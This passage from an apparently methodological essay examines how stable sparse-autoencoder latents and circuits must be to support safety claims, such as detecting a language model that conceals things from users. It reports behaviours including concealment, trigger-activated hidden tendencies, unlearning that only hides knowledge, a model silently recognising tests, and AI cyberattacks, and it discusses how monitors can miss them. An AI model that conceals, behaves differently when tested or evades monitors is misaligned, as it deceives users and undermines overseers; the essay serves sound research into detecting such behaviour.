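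In the language experiments, $r$ was as high as 59. Each of the 100 training prompts was deleted with probability 0.99, so a typical run used about one prompt. The guarantee is strong, but it applies to edges that a search finds from very little data.

The extra computing is modest. For an image network, a single search took one second, and 1,000 separate searches would have taken 1,007 seconds. Because the search scores each image separately, Anani and colleagues could store and reuse the scores, which cut the total to 2.4 seconds. The need for more data is a bigger limitation. With 50 images per class, a high deletion rate left too few for the search to work well, whereas with 1,000 images even $r=59$ gave better circuits than the ordinary search.

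Leaving out unstable parts also made the circuits smaller without making them less accurate. On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the network's channels, while the best ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of the channels. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, both kinds were correct on every prompt, but the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges.

The guarantee covers only changes to the dataset, so a different output measure, corruption or search method could still produce a different circuit. Certification also does not rule out other circuits that fit equally well.

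For a tree of tasks, certification could replace each distance with a range. In an invented example, two tasks have 60 edges certified "in" for both, 20 certified "in" for one and "out" for the other, and 20 certified "in" for one but undecided for the other. The Jaccard index is 0.60 if the undecided edges are all out of the other circuit, and 0.80 if they are all in it. A branch that appears throughout this range doesn't depend on the undecided edges.

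### Attribution graphs and their supernodes

An attribution graph is a circuit for a single prompt, with features instead of attention heads as its nodes. The graphs are hard to read, so researchers merge features with similar roles into supernodes, such as one for "Texas" or "say a capital city". A hierarchy of supernodes therefore depends on how the features were first grouped.

Until recently, people did this grouping by hand. *ADAG* (2026) automates it by comparing which inputs affect each feature and which outputs the feature affects, and then clustering the features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model, which first groups the 50 most influential features, then assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally revises the groups. The prompt instructs it to use specific labels rather than broad ones and to separate features for a concept from features that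 make the model being studied output the word. These choices are sensible, but they partly determine which levels a hierarchy can have.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares its supernodes with matched random groups to test whether the grouping beats chance. It does not measure how sensitive the groups are to its thresholds, which the team adjusted on pilot examples. No one appears to have published how often the same supernodes reappear when the analysis is repeated.

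The nearest result comes from *CircuitSteer* (2026), which found circuits of SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B from two random draws of examples and combined each circuit's decoder vectors into directions for steering the model. Between draws, the edges had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The steering directions were much more stable, with average cosines of 0.90 and 0.97. Averaging many vectors hides changes in individual edges, so a circuit can be reliable enough for steering even when its list of parts, which a supernode depends on, is not.

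A researcher could first test supernodes with little compute by repeating the grouping of a single graph with different random seeds, thresholds or batch orders and recording the results in a consensus matrix. The next step would be to paraphrase the prompt, and the one after that to retrain the dictionary, which would require matching latents between the old and new dictionaries before comparing the groupings.

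## How stable must a result be before a safety conclusion rests on it?

How stable a result must be depends on its use, as with the circuits in *CircuitSteer*, which were more reliable for steering than as lists of parts. Suppose a researcher finds a branch of latents that are active when a language model conceals something from its user. She might draw any of four conclusions from it, and each needs different evidence:

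| Claim | Other seeds | New data | Other methods | Controls | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network has a feature for concealment | helpful | essential | helpful | untrained network | only to show that the network uses it |
| A monitor built on the branch catches concealment | only if the SAE will change | essential | as competitors | simple baselines | not needed |
| Editing the branch reduces concealment | only if the SAE will change | essential | helpful | random edits | essential |
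| No other branch carries the tendency | essential | essential | essential | planted tendencies | essential |

### A feature for concealment exists

One good example is enough to show that a feature exists, although finding it again with other seeds makes an accident of training less likely. If a latent for concealment appears with one seed but not with nine others, it may still be a genuine feature that the other nine dictionaries missed. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for Supreme Court citations that was easy to interpret even though it had no counterpart in the other SAE.

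Searching a large dictionary for a matching latent is a bigger danger, because some latents can match by chance. Suppose a researcher has six transcripts with concealment and six without, and looks for a latent that is active on exactly the first six. A latent that is active on a random six of the twelve has a 1/924 chance of passing, so a dictionary of 16,384 such latents would contain about 18 that pass by luck. The chance that any of these also separates a second set of twelve is only about 2%, so testing on new transcripts would probably rule them all out. The new transcripts should differ in wording and subject, or a latent for the phrase "don't tell" could pass as well. The researcher should also run the same search on an untrained network, because SAEs trained on randomized networks also produce latents that score well for interpretability.

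Even a well-established feature for concealment doesn't show that the model tends to conceal things. A model trained on spy novels needs some way to represent concealment, whether or not it ever conceals anything. For that, a researcher has to show that the feature is active when the model itself is concealing something, and that changing the feature changes what the model does.

### The monitor catches concealment

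Researchers can judge a monitor almost entirely by its results. They fix the dictionary, the latents and the alarm threshold, then count how many incidents the monitor catches and how many harmless transcripts set it off. Training with another seed might have produced different latents, but the monitor doesn't use them. The seed matters when a developer retrains the SAE, perhaps after an update to the model, and expects the old test results to carry over.

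Testing a monitor on new data matters much more, because one that works on English conversations may fail on computer code or on an agent's commands. The monitor should also be compared with other methods, since a branch of latents adds little if a keyword search catches as many incidents. Shone and Dunlap (2026) made this kind of comparison for individual neurons in open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

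Using neurons also avoids having to retrain a dictionary and match latents between runs, because neurons are part of the network. The choice of neurons can still depend on the text and the selection method.

### The edit changes the behaviour

An edit tests the network directly, so if subtracting a branch's decoder vectors halves the rate of concealment on new prompts, that result holds even if another seed would have produced different latents. The main comparison is with random edits of the same size, because any large change to the activations can disrupt a model. A model that can no longer write a coherent answer will also conceal less, so the researcher has to measure abilities that the edit should leave unchanged.

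*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends checking a latent for necessity, sufficiency and specificity. A latent is necessary if removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, sufficient if activating it alone produces the behaviour, and specific if its effects match the concept and nothing else. A latent can detect concealment well and still fail these checks. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model, which suggests using different criteria to choose latents for editing than for monitoring.

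A successful edit may also leave the underlying ability in place. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models gave fewer correct answers on the relevant benchmark, but most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. So an edit can reduce concealment without eliminating the tendency to conceal.

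### No other branch carries the tendency

A single counterexample anywhere in the network is enough to refute this claim, but the dictionary might not contain it. Training more dictionaries with different seeds helps if each has some chance of finding it. If each new dictionary has a 30% chance of containing the missing branch, five dictionaries will all miss it with probability $0.7^5 \approx 17\%$, and twenty will almost never all miss it. But more seeds can't reveal a branch that the training objective always merges into other latents, so the researcher also needs methods with different biases.

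Some of the network's behaviour may be missing from every dictionary a researcher trains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model with cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but have latents that can write to several later layers. The model's top next-token prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. A list of latents that leaves out this much cannot support a claim about everything in the model.

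The choice of text also matters, because a tendency that appears only after a trigger, such as a certain date in the prompt, may leave no trace in the activations on any other text. Interventions can help, but they are better at showing that a tendency remains than that it is gone. If concealment continues after the researcher removes the known branch, there must be another route. If it stops, the edit may have removed the tendency or only hidden it, so she should also try to bring it back with new prompts or a little further training.

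The most useful control is to plant tendencies in copies of the model and see how many the search finds. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that another branch exists. If her search finds 80% of planted branches, then finding nothing in the original model lowers that chance to $0.02/0.92 \approx 2\%$. If her search finds only 30% of planted branches, the chance is still $0.07/0.97 \approx 7\%$, so finding nothing is weak evidence that no other branch exists.

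### What a few seeds can establish

Let $q$ be the probability that a latent fails to reappear in a new run. If the runs are independent, the latent reappears in all $n$ of them with probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, with a match in every one | Upper bound on the failure rate |
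|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 95 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

When all $n$ runs match, the bound is close to $3/n$ for $n$ of about 20 or more. A single miss raises it considerably, for example to 22% with 19 matches in 20 runs.

A latent that reappears half the time has a 25% chance of passing Lim and colleagues' two-seed test and a 6% chance of passing the four-seed version they used as a check. These tests are reliable enough for finding statistics that predict stability across thousands of latents, where some wrong labels only add noise, but not for showing that a particular latent is stable.

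The bound is too pessimistic for a typical latent, because it ignores what researchers already know about the rest of the dictionary. As a rough version of the distribution in GPT-2, suppose that 50% of latents always return, 10% never do, and the other 40% have return rates spread evenly from 5% to 95%. About 90% of the latents that return in five out of five runs would then be ones that always return. But rare latents tend to be less stable, and a latent for a dangerous behaviour may well be rare. If only 10% of rare latents always return and 50% never do, the figure drops to 65%.

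More seeds also can't make up for a lack of variety in the runs. A perfect record across Gerasimov and colleagues' 95 comparison SAEs limits the failure rate to 3% for a new seed, but not for a new corpus or objective.

The same formula applies to a monitor's test cases. A monitor that catches all 20 test incidents could still miss 14% of similar ones, and lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 incidents without a miss. The formula assumes independent incidents, and 299 transcripts written from one template are closer to one incident than to 299.

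### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers have adopted the cosine threshold of 0.7 largely by custom. Lim and colleagues took it from Gerasimov and colleagues, and Jedryszek and Crook took their matching measures from Paulo and Belrose. A much lower threshold would be enough to rule out chance matches. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 16,384 random latents typically has a cosine of only about 0.14.

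A better argument supports a value near 0.7. If two latents in the new dictionary are perpendicular, the squares of their cosines with any old latent add up to at most 1. At most one of them can therefore have a cosine above $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$, so a match above that value is unique among perpendicular latents. But real decoder vectors often aren't perpendicular, and a high cosine doesn't show that the matched latents are active on the same inputs.

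Jedryszek and Crook more convincingly defend another of their cut-offs, which counts a latent as alive if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors is above 0.1. In their SAEs, these cosines fall into two well-separated groups, so moving the cut-off makes little difference. Researchers who use 0.7 could plot the cosines of the best matches in the same way and repeat the analysis at 0.6 and 0.8.

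The cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.95 for unstable and stable latents are also mostly conventional. Gerasimov and colleagues chose them to study the two ends of the distribution, which is reasonable given the peaks near 0 and 1, but did not derive them from any use of the latents. With 95 comparison runs, a latent can fail in four of them and still count as stable, but its true failure rate could be as high as 9%.

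Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share 89% of their edges. The team calls the threshold a "tentative suggestion" and does not derive it. It is demanding by current standards, since the average in their own bootstrap experiments was 0.56.

A mean of 0.8 can also hide the fact that the search finds two different circuits. Suppose half of the resamples give one circuit, half give another, and the two circuits have an index of 0.6 with each other. Pairs from the same half score 1.0 and pairs from different halves score 0.6, so the mean is about 0.8. This is a realistic worry, because some of the distributions for GPT-2 Small had more than one peak. Plotting all the pairwise values would show this. The proposed bar also covers only the choice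 of prompts, so Méloux and colleagues separately recommend testing other settings and other ways of corrupting the prompt.

None of these thresholds reflects what happens if the result is wrong. A developer who cites a circuit as a reason to release a model can tolerate much less instability than a researcher who uses the same circuit to choose her next experiment.

### Can good performance replace stable features?

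Google DeepMind's interpretability team puts much more weight on performance. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving safety problems directly, using empirical feedback to measure progress. A talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recommends proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety problem and which researchers can test on today's models.

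This approach suggests a strong objection to demanding stable features. A monitor that does well on data not used to build it is a good monitor, even if its latents are only one of many ways to divide up the activations. Two monitors could use different latents and both catch concealment, just as a mercury thermometer and an electronic one both measure temperature with no parts in common.

For monitors and edits, the objection is largely right. A rule against latents that depend on the seed would throw away tools that work.

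Testing can't establish that something is absent, because a test set contains only cases that somebody knew how to find or create. Suppose a monitor catches all 299 incidents in a test, and every one came from the branch the researcher already knew about. The miss rate for incidents of that kind is then probably below 1%. But if a second branch produces concealment in other situations, the test provides no information about it, and neither would a larger test of the same kind.

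A model can also perform well for the wrong reason. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, point out that a neural network can predict where a protein binds to DNA from the overall share of the letters G and C, without using the binding site. They conclude that researchers have to evaluate predictions and explanations separately. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, note a related problem in statistics, where a method can estimate a quantity well without giving a valid measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Likewise, a monitor may have a high detection rate even though there is no sound estimate of what it misses.

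A defender of the pragmatic view could answer that absence can also be tested by performance, by planting tendencies and measuring how many a search finds. Anthropic has such a benchmark, in which an AI agent investigates a model that researchers trained to misbehave. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave these agents a tool that translates activation vectors into written descriptions. The tool learns by having a second module rebuild each vector from its description. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the training data that caused the misbehavior.

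Testing a search on planted tendencies is the right kind of evidence for a claim of absence, but planted tendencies may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. If so, the measured detection rate overstates how often the search finds the latter, by an unknown amount. Behavioural tests have the same weakness, since a clean record covers only the situations tested. With either kind of evidence, a developer can defend the claim that "this search, which finds 80% of planted tendencies, found no other branch", but would find it much harder to defend the claim that "there is no other branch".

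### What developers report

Developers now use interpretability mainly to catch and investigate bad behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain whole networks to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the text may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team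 doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

An investigation of one incident claims only that something happened in a few transcripts, so confirming it with an independent method matters more than having a reproducible dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked this way before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Their tool's descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognized it was being tested without saying so. They then checked such findings with other interpretability techniques and varied prompts.

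SAE latents remain in use as well. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), researchers typically start from transcripts with worrying behaviour, identify important active features, and then use these as probes to monitor other transcripts or as parts of attribution graphs. The update also introduces a new kind of SAE, which learns from the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation instead of from single tokens. A language model judged the results in two ways:

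| Measure | Turn-averaged SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Picks out the right turn from ten, given its features | 74% | 95% |
| Judge prefers its features as a complete description | 77% | 23% |

Neither measure involves retraining, and the update gives no figure for how many features reappear with another seed. The omission isn't surprising, since Anthropic presents the update as preliminary work, comparable to a short talk at a lab meeting. The missing figure may not matter much for a probe that researchers test separately. It matters more for the earlier step, when they read a transcript's active features to see what might be wrong, because another dictionary could have led them to look at something else.

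OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for internal use whose first layer consists of activation probes. A probe is a small classifier that works directly on activations, so it needs no dictionary. The later layers are, in order, a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and people. OpenAI evaluates the system by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat it.

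These tests all measure performance, so they are the right kind of evidence for a claim that a monitor works, but they would not support a claim that the model has no other dangerous tendencies. The UK government's AI Security Institute is cautious even about performance, warning in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are "poorly understood".

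### A model from genomics

Zhou and colleagues want interpretability research in genomics to adopt some of the discipline of clinical trials, which have to report harms as well as successes. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. In 86% of them, researchers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on looking at the results and judging whether they made sense, and fewer than 3% included laboratory experiments to check them. Most papers presented one to three successes and typically didn't mention whether the method had failed elsewhere.

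To see what this practice can hide, Zhou and colleagues applied five methods to three neural networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA. Each method scores how much each letter of the sequence matters for the prediction. The average rank correlation was below 0.4 for every pair of methods. For the pair that agreed best on the 20 most important letters, the mean Jaccard index was 0.494. Two sets of 20 with that index share about 13 letters, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the positions. The comparison with known binding sites is more worrying, because in one of the networks all five methods did reasonably well for a protein with a long, clear binding site but almost always missed the sites of two other proteins.

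They propose three tiers of checks, ordered by cost:

1. Every study should use at least three different kinds of method, compare the results with random scores and shuffled sequences, choose numerical criteria in advance, and report results for all test cases.
2. Studies with more computing time should mask the letters that a method marks as important, compare the effect with masking random letters, and repeat the test under varied conditions.
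3. Studies with laboratory resources should choose targets by random sampling across the whole range of scores, register them before the experiment, and publish the failures too.

If the first-tier methods disagree strongly or do no better than chance, the explanations are probably unreliable, so the researcher should stop.

Ordering the tests from least to most effort would suit feature hierarchies well. A researcher could first repeat the clustering with other settings and on null data, then retrain the SAE, and only then run interventions and tests with planted tendencies. But the guidelines don't ask for retraining with another seed, which belongs in the second tier for SAEs. Leaving it out made little difference for the methods in the audit because none of them learns a dictionary.

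The stopping rule also needs an exception. Absorption can make activation coverage and decoder cosine disagree even when the parent-child relationship is real, so a researcher who sees strong disagreement should check for absorption before abandoning the branch.

Biologists can check an explanation against binding sites that other experiments have confirmed. Adapting their methods to language models cannot provide the same check, because nobody has a list of a model's true features. Tendencies that researchers deliberately plant in a model are the closest substitute.

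### A reporting checklist

A report on a branch of latents or a circuit should let readers judge whether the evidence fits the claim. For a safety conclusion, it should:

1. State whether the claim concerns existence, detection, editing or absence.
2. Give the number of seeds, text samples, widths and training objectives, and say which of these stayed fixed.
3. Name the matching rule and its threshold, and repeat the main result with a stricter and a looser threshold.
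4. Give the support for each important branch with a confidence interval, over all runs as well as over the runs that contain all its latents.
5. Show the same measurements for null data or an untrained network.
6. Report performance on data that played no part in choosing the latents, with the number of independent test cases.
7. For an edit, include the effects of random edits of the same size and any changes in unrelated abilities.
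8. For a claim of absence, give the share of planted tendencies that the search found and how much of the model's behaviour the dictionary fails to reproduce.
9. List the branches that disappeared and the analyses that failed.
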